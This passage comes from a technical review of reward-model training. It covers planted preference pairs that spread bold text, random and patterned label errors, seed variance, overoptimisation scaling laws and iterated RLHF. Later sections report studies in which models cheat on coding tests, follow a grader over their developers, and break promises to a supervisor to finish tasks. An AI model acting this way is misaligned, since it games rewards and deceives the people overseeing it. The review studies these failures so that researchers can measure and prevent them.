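| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

The last column shows scores from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers against reference answers, with a correction for length. These scores improved steadily while the formatting spread.

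Bold text spread much further with iterative DPO and PPO, where the reward model keeps scoring new responses as the policy changes, so each round can build on what scored well in the last. After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO had produced about as much formatting as offline DPO had on all 60,000.

It is harder to tell how much of this came from the planted pairs. Zhang and colleagues also list two public models that other teams had trained from the same starting point, using reward models with no planted pairs. One, trained with iterative DPO, used bold text in 41.5% of its responses, more than any policy in the table. The other, trained with PPO, used lists in 57.4%. Those reward models had also learned from more data, so the planted pairs aren't the only difference, but the results show that formatting can become this common without planted pairs.

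A separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues did include a matched control. They ran offline DPO from a different starting model, which already used a lot of formatting, with four reward models. The control was trained on the filtered data alone, and the other three were also trained on planted pairs. Bold text and lists became more common under all four, but the increase was larger with the planted pairs. Adding bold pairs increased bold text in particular.

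### Why deleting the examples was not enough

The policy trained with the filtered reward model still used more formatting than before. A reward model trained without any comparisons involving bold text still scores such text, using what it learned from other comparisons and from pretraining. For example, if the remaining data favour well-organised answers, some of that preference may carry over to bold headings and lists. Zhang and colleagues do not identify the cause.

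Removing every pair with bold text or lists also deleted 57% of the data and lowered the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models agree with known preferences. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.4% on difficult chat questions and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety. The filtered model's win rate for bold text was 49.0% in this experiment, compared with 57.5% in the earlier one. The leftover bias in the reward model may therefore be partly noise, though the policies' increased formatting is harder to explain that way.

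A different correction worked better. Zhang and colleagues gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. This lowered the win rates to 50.5% for bold text and 53.0% for lists, and accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same or improved. But developers have to know which feature to correct for and have a way to count it.

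### Random errors in the labels

The planted pairs all pushed the scores in the same direction. Random labelling errors don't, and their expected effect is easy to work out. Suppose that labellers prefer A to B with probability p, and that a fraction s of the labels, chosen at random, are then flipped. The preference recorded in the data becomes

0.5 + (1 − 2s) × (p − 0.5)

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, and 30% of the labels are then flipped at random. The recorded preference for A falls to 66%, and the fitted gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.20 to 0.66. With unlimited data, random flips compress the scores without changing which response ranks higher, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. Compressed scores act like a stronger KL penalty, so the policy should improve less, but in the same direction. In a finite dataset, random flips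 also disturb the ranking.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured the effects of changing the preference labels and of changing only the random seed on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 training comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random, then trained an 86-million-parameter reward model with five seeds per condition and a 2-billion-parameter one with three.

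With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy on clean test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% flipped it was still above 61%. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster, so a developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the change. Wu estimates that the gap halved when 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Under the formula, 16% wrong labels would reduce the gap for a 90-to-10 preference to about 55% of its original size, so the smaller model behaved roughly as expected.

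However, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped at random. Length is easy to learn, so a reward model may still pick it up when noise hides subtler qualities. If so, random errors can strengthen the model's bias towards length even when they are unrelated to length.

Wu also had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen responses with the clean reward model. Choosing from more responses improved these scores less as the share of flipped labels rose, and at 50% it no longer improved them at all. The corrupted models' own scores still rose with the number of responses. The choice depends only on how a model ranks the responses, so the flipped labels must have changed the rankings as well as the scale of the scores. But the clean model is itself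 a reward model trained on the same dataset, so the result shows that the corrupted models agreed with it less, and is only indirect evidence that they chose worse responses.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for random errors, using labels that also record how strongly someone prefers a response. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, and 75.7% when half were. A random label is still correct about half the time, so making 50% of labels random is roughly as harmful as flipping 25% of them.

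Public data can contain large errors. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues used. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Errors that depend on the content of a response can do far more damage than random errors at the same rate. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares the two using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons. It measures accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the model's implicit reward is higher for the chosen response.

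| Labels flipped | Accuracy, random flips | Accuracy, flips that depend on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

With 10% of preferences flipped, random flips lowered accuracy by one percentage point, and length-dependent flips lowered it by almost twelve, leaving the model barely better than guessing. The figures in the last column don't fall steadily as more preferences are flipped, which suggests that chance variation between runs accounts for a few points of the difference. The training method also matters. A variant of DPO designed to tolerate noise lost only about four points with 10% length-dependent flips, but with 40% its accuracy fell to 44.9%, so it ranked most test pairs incorrectly.

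The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs contain them. In another experiment, Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps. The smaller reward model then ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the one trained on clean labels. Flipping labels at random at the same rate changed 20% of the rankings, and reversing the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps changed 23%.

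*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that real labelling errors cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts. If so, experiments that flip labels uniformly at random are too optimistic. Wu's experiment is probably too pessimistic, because it reversed every close call, and real labellers would get some of those right even when the two responses are similar.

Changing many labels can also improve the data. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that a trained reward model disagreed with, which were 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a dataset of summaries. Policies trained with DPO on the datasets with flipped labels improved more over the starting model than policies trained on the originals, probably because the flips corrected more mistakes than they introduced. Zhang and colleagues changed the data far less and made the reward model worse, so the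 number of altered labels is a poor predictor of the effect.

### Changing whose judgements count

Developers can also change the recorded preferences by choosing different labellers, without editing any labels. The effect was small in the InstructGPT experiment, where the reward model was about three percentage points less accurate for labellers whose judgements it had not been trained on. Other groups of labellers may differ more. Wu asked 50 people recruited online to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, and their choices matched the existing labels 56% of the time. Relabelling those pairs with one new judgement each would therefore reverse about 44% of the labels.

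*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, examines what happens when developers remove inconsistent raters. It uses PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a rater as inconsistent on a pair of similar prompts if the two ratings were at least 15 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in different words. The typical rater was inconsistent on about a third of similar pairs.

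When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on average, than those in the less consistent half. The abstract presents this difference as the effect of filtering, but the analysis gives it as the gap between the two halves.

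So a routine quality filter can make a dataset stricter. If inconsistent raters made random mistakes around the same average as other raters, removing them would not raise the average rating.

The link between consistency and strictness may come partly from the rating scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing raters also shrinks the panel, which can change the result of close votes no matter who is removed. The 18.6% should therefore be compared with the share of verdicts that change after removing the same number of raters at random.

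Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering of this kind improves a reward model. They also found that demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation in consistency. Developers therefore could not use these characteristics to screen for consistency in advance, and would have to ask each person some questions more than once.

People can give very different answers when asked the same question again. In PRISM, another dataset of human ratings, one person rated the same exchange, a greeting of "Hello" and a friendly reply, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers argue that such ratings reflect no preference. If they are right, part of the apparent difference between two groups of labellers comes from individuals rating inconsistently.

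### When preferences change partway through

Old labels can also become wrong when people change their minds. Son and colleagues simulated this in three ways, each with training data spanning 100 time steps, and tested the trained models on the preferences that held at the end. One dataset shifted gradually from the survey answers of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Another switched abruptly from one reward model's labels to another's. A third moved from labels that rewarded helpfulness to labels that rewarded safety, either abruptly or gradually. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each dataset with standard DPO and, separately, with their own version, which gives older comparisons less weight.

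Standard DPO did worst when the change was recent and affected most of the comparisons, because most of the data then reflected the old preferences and the model learned those. For the abrupt switch between reward models, Son and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, which gives the newer comparisons much more weight than their share of the data.

| First step with new preferences | Share of the data after the change | Share of the weight after discounting |
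|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

Discounting therefore gives the new preferences most of the weight even when they make up only a fifth of the data. In the most severe cases it raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. On the survey data, standard DPO reached about 55% and the discounted version more than 60%. When preferences changed gradually from helpfulness to safety, the discounted version was over 10 points more accurate. Adding the date to each prompt without discounting made no real difference.

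Discounting wastes data when preferences haven't changed. At a factor of 0.95, 100 time steps carry about as much information as 39 steps at full weight. Yet the discounted version matched standard DPO when preferences stayed the same, possibly because there was more data than it needed.

The simulated changes were large. When preferences switched at step 81 and the two reward models disagreed on every comparison, 80% of the training labels contradicted current preferences. Son and colleagues found little difference between the methods when the old and new labels conflicted on 70% of comparisons or fewer. A modest change in real preferences might therefore do little harm to accuracy, the only outcome they measured in these experiments. In the experiments on helpfulness and safety, they set the discount factor using the date of the change, which developers would not normally know. The exact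 setting may not matter much, because final accuracy in a simpler simulation without a language model was similar for factors from 0.5 to 0.9.

### The same data with a different seed

All these experiments compare training runs, which differ even when the data stays the same. A number called the random seed determines the starting values of any new parameters and the order in which the model sees the comparisons. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of how to train language models, describes repeating a run with new seeds as the control condition for comparing two recipes. The repeats show how much results vary when the recipe stays the same. In that study, this spread was roughly twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote, which doesn't cover differences between runs.

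Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of this kind on reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each copy as a reward model five times. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size, all trained on the same comparisons. The pretraining seed also determined which part of a large text collection each copy saw, so the copies had slightly different pretraining data as well as different starting values.

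The 25 reward models looked very similar on held-out comparisons. For the largest size, with 3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on assistant dialogues, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points. Differences appeared when the reward models chose among new responses from a policy. This table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same response.

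| Responses to choose from | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Dialogues, same pretraining | Dialogues, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |

Two reward models that differed only in their random seeds, including the pretraining seed, usually picked different responses as the best of 16, though they agreed much more often than the roughly 6% expected by chance. When one reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, scores from reward models with other pretraining seeds improved only about three-quarters as much as its own, so some of the apparent gain was specific to the model that did the picking.

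The reward models disagreed even more as a policy trained against one of them, especially with a weak KL penalty. On the dialogue task, Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with five reward models that came from different pretraining runs but used the same preference comparisons. Three of the policies ended up using a list format in roughly half of their answers, although only about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses in the preference data had one. If the preference data had also differed slightly, an experimenter comparing one of those three policies with one of the other two might well have blamed the data for the difference.

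When Wu flipped 10% of the labels, the smaller reward model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the clean one, but this could be mostly ordinary variation between runs. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiments, which used data from the same source, changing only the fine-tuning seed altered the choice between two responses in 12 to 14% of cases. The models and test pairs were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

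Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, compared the scores from ten reward models trained on the same data of about 50,000 pairs. For a typical response, the ten scores had a variance of around 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses also varied substantially, so the models differed by more than a constant offset. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, increasing the gap from 0 to 2 points raises the predicted preference for the chosen response from 50% to 88%.

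The ten models shared most of their parameters, however. Banerjee and colleagues trained one reward model based on Gemma-2B, a small language model, then froze most of it and attached nine more scoring layers, or heads. Ten complete reward models might disagree more, because they would also differ in how they represent the text. But the heads trained for only half a pass through the data at a low learning rate, so some of the variation may be left over from their random starting values. The study is better evidence that scores vary than of how much they vary in a normal pipeline.

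Policy training also adds randomness. Banerjee and colleagues used PPO to train 80 copies of GPT-2, an early and much smaller language model, with the average of the ten heads as the reward. When a larger reward model scored the results, 29% of the copies scored no higher than the model they started from. All 80 copies used the same data and reward model, so the differences between them came from policy training alone. When the researchers penalised changes more heavily where the ten heads disagreed, the share fell to 5%.

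The variation depends on what the experimenter measures. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model with five different seeds and found a spread of about 0.011 in its overall score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. In one category, which tests subtle differences between responses, the spread was 0.072. A benchmark's average can therefore be stable while the score in one category varies, which matters because reports of drift often concern a single behaviour.

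A difference between two experiments can't be attributed to the data unless the experimenters repeated both with several seeds. Wu found that accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points after flipping 10% of the labels. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, as it did for Eisenstein and colleagues' smallest dialogue models, two single runs on identical data would differ by more than 0.9 points about a third of the time. With five seeds on each side, the averages would differ by that much by chance only about 4% of the time, so Wu's repetitions make the result fairly convincing.

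Zhang and colleagues do not report repeating any runs with different seeds. However, the win rate rose with every increase in dose, which is some evidence that the effect is not due to chance. If the dose had no effect, the four results for bold text would come out in ascending order once in 24 tries, and the five results for lists once in 120. We can therefore trust the direction of the effect, but not its exact size at each dose.

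*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used a better design for separating the effect of the data from the effect of the seed. It trained policies on eleven data mixtures with different political leanings and repeated every stage with three seeds, keeping the examples and other settings the same. DPO was generally less sensitive to the seed than GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model trains on its own samples. In GRPO, different seeds produce different samples, which receive different rewards, so small differences can build up during training. Experiments that train policies with GRPO probably need more repetitions than those that only fit a reward model.

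Repeating a run with different random seeds will not reveal an error that every run shares. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to write summaries, the summaries grew much longer with each of their five reward models, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The summaries still doubled in length when the researchers averaged the five models' scores.

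## Experiments that follow a reward model through policy optimisation

Most of the experiments so far tested a reward model or a policy once, at the end of training. Testing a policy at many points during training also shows when its responses stop improving and how quickly they get worse. Nearly all of these studies use a gold reward model in place of people.

### The 2022 scaling law

Researchers had often seen policies get worse after too much optimisation against a reward model, but nobody had measured the effect carefully before Gao and colleagues did in 2022. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of different sizes, using best-of-n sampling and PPO. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. This doesn't change the policy, but a larger n applies more optimisation. Most of the PPO runs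 had no KL penalty.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answers a small proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest as the number of responses grew.

| Responses to choose from | Highest-scoring answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
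| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score rises because a larger pool offers more chances of a high score. The gold score is erratic on a single question, and the gold model also makes mistakes. It scored "pothole" slightly above the correct answer, "sponge".

Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores follow smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

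best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a describes the early improvement and b how strongly the curve bends downwards, and each method has its own values of both. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

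Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using pools of up to 1,000 responses, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is good evidence that it does more than fit existing data. The reinforcement-learning formula was tested less rigorously, and it can't hold for very small changes to the policy because its slope at zero is infinite.

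Larger proxies had a smaller b. In reinforcement learning, a single value of a fitted every proxy size, so b alone captured the benefit of a larger reward model. Gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so the peak is sensitive to b. If a is three times b, for example, reducing b by 10% nearly doubles the KL divergence at the peak and raises the peak gold reward by about a quarter. A modest change in the quality of a reward model can therefore greatly change how far a policy can be optimised against it before gold reward starts to fall.

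Training on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though less regularly than enlarging the proxy did. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives an average penalty of 0.693 per held-out comparison. Repeating the same data hardly helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the penalty to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons lowered it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

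At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold reward, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did raise the proxy reward, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach a similar proxy reward, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

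Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance. Selecting for high proxy scores then partly selects for noise, so each extra point of proxy reward brings only half a point of gold reward on average, but the gold reward still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to policy shift. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

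### How much optimisation the data can support

The 2022 formulas don't say how far a developer can safely optimise with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a rule from a simplified model. They prove that the gain in gold reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt.

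The K term is there because a policy close to its starting point can shift only a limited amount of probability onto its best responses. The M term comes from the limited data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. The policy can do no better than the best of those 2pM, and the largest of N normally distributed values is about σ√(2 ln N) above the average.

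If p is 0.01, then 10,000 comparisons support about 5.3 nats of optimisation and a gain of at most 3.3σ. With 100,000 comparisons, the limits are 7.6 nats and 3.9σ, so ten times the data raises the maximum gain by only about a fifth. Losing a random tenth of the comparisons would lower the useful KL divergence by about 0.1 nats. The rule is based on the number of comparisons, so it does not exclude a larger effect when the tenth all favour the same feature.

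Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the limit, and show that the same rule holds when labellers make Bradley-Terry errors. They recommend increasing K in line with ln(pM), because a smaller K leaves information unused and a larger K risks overoptimisation.

Their model assumes that each response's gold reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution. A comparison therefore provides no information about other similar responses, whereas a real reward model generalises between them. The parameter p partly stands in for this generalisation, but developers cannot measure p directly. The rule is therefore more useful for deciding how fast to raise the budget as data accumulate than for setting its size in nats.

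The theory also doesn't predict the decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy score is the best possible estimate of each response's gold reward given the comparisons, so the average gold reward equals the average proxy reward and levels off without falling. A decline requires a proxy that is estimated incorrectly from the data or generalises badly from them.

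To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach by choosing from up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, ln M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The highest gold reward clearly grew much more slowly than √M, but the figures for √(ln M) and ln M are too close to show which fits better. With clean labels, √(ln M) predicted significantly better than ln M for both larger proxies. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy very slightly better.

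The datasets grew by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest covered only two prompts. The results may therefore reflect more varied prompts as much as more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training any policies, and this kept every test below about 9 nats. They also fitted the peak gain without directly testing the recommended budget.

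### Collecting new comparisons in each round

The usual remedy for policy shift is to collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model on them, and optimise again. Gao and colleagues predicted, but did not test, that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add b × d × ln k to the gold reward if a and b stayed the same.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. Their proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced the human labellers. In each round, they added 1,000 comparisons and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 instructions it hadn't trained on. They used eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four. The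 KL penalty was so weak that it subtracted only 0.02 points of reward when the policy moved 200 nats.

In the first round, the gold reward rose, then collapsed once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200 nats, ending below its starting level. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward even at high KL divergence. Their gains depended on three choices.

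| Choice in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them | Using all of them did best, especially from 50 to 200 nats |
| Which reward to optimise | The latest reward model, the average or lowest score from all rounds, or a model with averaged parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters; average and lowest scores improved most at 160 million |
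| Where to start the policy | The original model, the last policy, or a point between them | The original model was the most reliable |

These results help to separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data. A reward model trained on only the latest comparisons had 1,000 in every round, yet policies trained against it did much better in the fourth round than in the first. The improvement must have come from comparing responses closer to those the policy was then producing. Pooling the data improved the policies further, either because the reward model had four times as many comparisons or because they covered a wider range of responses. Training on 4,000 comparisons of the original model's responses would help to distinguish between these explanations.

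Gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The formula from Gao and colleagues also predicts shrinking gains, since ln k rises by 0.69 from the first round to the second but only 0.29 from the third to the fourth. However, the formula describes a policy that continues from where the last round stopped, which was the worst option in practice. Policies that continued this way, using a sample of comparisons from all rounds, overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward then stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

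Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to long optimisation, which they say left too little variety in the policy's responses. A better reward model can only reinforce good responses if the policy still produces some. Starting from a point between the old and new policies improved the average steadily, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely did not recover. Restarting from the original model avoids the problem but discards any useful behaviour the policy had learned.

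Wolf and colleagues also explain why repeated rounds need not converge. Existing theory guarantees convergence if a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses it scores next. PPO can violate this condition because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy, as the closed-form optimum also shows. They offer this as an argument and didn't measure how often it happens.

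### Refitting the reward model without new labels

New comparisons are expensive, so some researchers try to adapt the reward model using the ones they already have. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a reward model fitted to the starting model's responses is statistically inconsistent for later policies. As comparisons from the starting model accumulate, the reward model approaches the best fit on that model's responses rather than the best fit on the current policy's responses.

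Their correction, importance weighting, makes the old comparisons stand in for new ones. Each comparison receives the weight

(current probability of A × current probability of B) / (starting probability of A × starting probability of B)

where A and B are the two responses. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write A and half as likely to write B, the comparison counts 1.5 times. Pairs that the current policy would often write therefore count more, and the weighted average penalty equals, in expectation, the penalty on fresh pairs from the current policy. With unlimited data, fitting to these weights gives the best fit on the current policy's responses.

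With limited data, a few comparisons can receive very large weights and dominate the fit. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. Weighting also can't supply kinds of responses that the dataset lacks, so the data still needs good coverage.

Ackermann and colleagues trained the policy on 100,000 samples, refitted the reward model with the new weights, and continued training from the current policy. They also made that policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the refitted reward model should be most accurate near it. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter gold model rated the policy's response higher than a reference answer.

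| Task and policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With correction, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries were substantial. The gains on chat were only three or four points and came from single runs, so they could be due to chance. Only the first row averages several seeds.

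Much of the improvement seems to come from moving the KL reference rather than from the weights. In a separate single-seed test on summaries, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain. Weakening the ordinary penalty didn't match the full method, so the choice of reference appears to matter as well as the strength of the penalty.

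The weights in the language-model experiments were also nearly equal, because Ackermann and colleagues raised each one to the power 0.001 to limit extreme values. This turns a weight of one million into 1.014. Part of the remaining gain may come from refitting alone, since a second reward model has different flaws from the first even when both are trained on the same data. The paper's clearest test of weighting is a two-dimensional toy problem that used the original weights. In that problem, the refitted reward model became more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the best possible reward, whereas ordinary PPO stalled.

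Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) try a different correction, MetaRM, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment Through Meta-Learning*. They found that as PPO progressed, a reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different responses from the same policy. MetaRM first adjusts the reward model's parameters to spread out its scores on the current policy's responses. It then uses the adjusted parameters to calculate an update that better fits the original comparisons, and applies that update to the parameters from before the adjustment. This favours comparisons that also help the reward model tell new responses apart.

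Dou and colleagues tested MetaRM on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy, with people and GPT-4 as judges. Human judges preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's on 44% of helpfulness prompts after the first round, 69% after the third and 65% after the fourth, with many ties. Results on summaries peaked at 77% in the fourth round. Each comparison used 100 prompts, so the early gains are convincing, but the later declines could be due to chance.

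Spreading the scores apart doesn't ensure that the better response gets the higher score. Training also tends to make a policy's responses more alike, and even a perfect reward model would then give them more similar scores. The shrinking differences are therefore weak evidence that the reward model became worse.

### Small policies and model judges

None of the policies in these studies had more than about 7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, which is some reason to expect similar curves for larger policies, though two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. They also say that their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the scaling laws may not hold for policies that can.

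A gold model also makes repeated labelling look easier than it is. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the labels in the fourth round were as accurate as those in the first, because the gold model defined which response was better. People may find later rounds harder, because optimisation favours responses that look good. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. If labellers are similarly misled by a policy's responses, new comparisons will reinforce the fault instead of correcting it.

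Dou and colleagues collected human judgements, which avoid part of this problem but cover few prompts and compare only finished rounds. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their summary experiment with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, and the win rate again rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%. That makes it less likely that the result depends on one particular gold model, but it doesn't show that people would agree.

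### Policies that follow the grader

A policy trained against a biased reward model can acquire a habit, such as using bold text, that persists until further training removes it. A more capable policy might instead learn to do whatever the information it has suggests its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the policy's responses, such as a reward model or a set of automatic tests. A change in the grader could then alter the policy's behaviour much more quickly.

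In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency, which they call reward-seeking, in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They used four checkpoints from a training run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preferences as fact. Describing those preferences in a prompt would have been a poor test, because a capable model may disbelieve the description or recognise it as a test.

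For each test they made two copies. One learned that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wants single ones, and the other learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

rate of double quotes when the grader rewards them − rate when leadership wants them

A positive difference means the copies followed the grader more than the leadership. The second authority is necessary because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference often inferred that the other parties shared it. Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with two other coding habits, and with users and a fictional EU law in place of the leadership.

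Later checkpoints followed the grader more, on average, across 14 sets of coding tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, and results were mixed on the other two. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the difference changed comparatively little.

A second experiment put honesty in conflict with completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a particular tool, and then needed that tool to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

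| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it received any documents, so the large change came from documents saying that the grader rewards honesty. A test involving falsifying regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

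The method also widened the average gap in the grader's favour for models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests, from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for another. The method worked less well on a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please users, which still followed the grader slightly more on three of four sets of tasks. They think this training had not fully overcome the original model's tendency to follow the grader.

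The upward trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Differences in how convincing the documents were could bias any one measurement, but they are less likely to explain the trend because every checkpoint used the same documents. The method worked only after extensive adjustments to the documents and training, so a small gap in a new model could simply mean that the method had failed.

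These experiments kept the grader fixed and changed the documents describing it. The documents described an automatic grader for code, not a reward model trained on comparisons. When developers retrain a reward model, the change would normally reach the policy only through the new scores, unless the policy was also given text describing them. The results make it plausible that a heavily trained policy would adapt its behaviour to a changed grader, even against its developers' wishes. Testing that directly would require changing the comparisons used to train a reward model and measuring how quickly early and late policy checkpoints respond.

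## Measurements that compare reward models before a policy is trained

Developers can compare a new reward model with the old one as soon as it is trained, before any policy is trained on its scores. Fixing a fault at this stage takes only some more labelling or another training run of the reward model. But two reward models always differ somewhat, if only because of the random seed, so a useful measurement has to identify the differences that would change a policy.

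### Held-out accuracy and benchmarks

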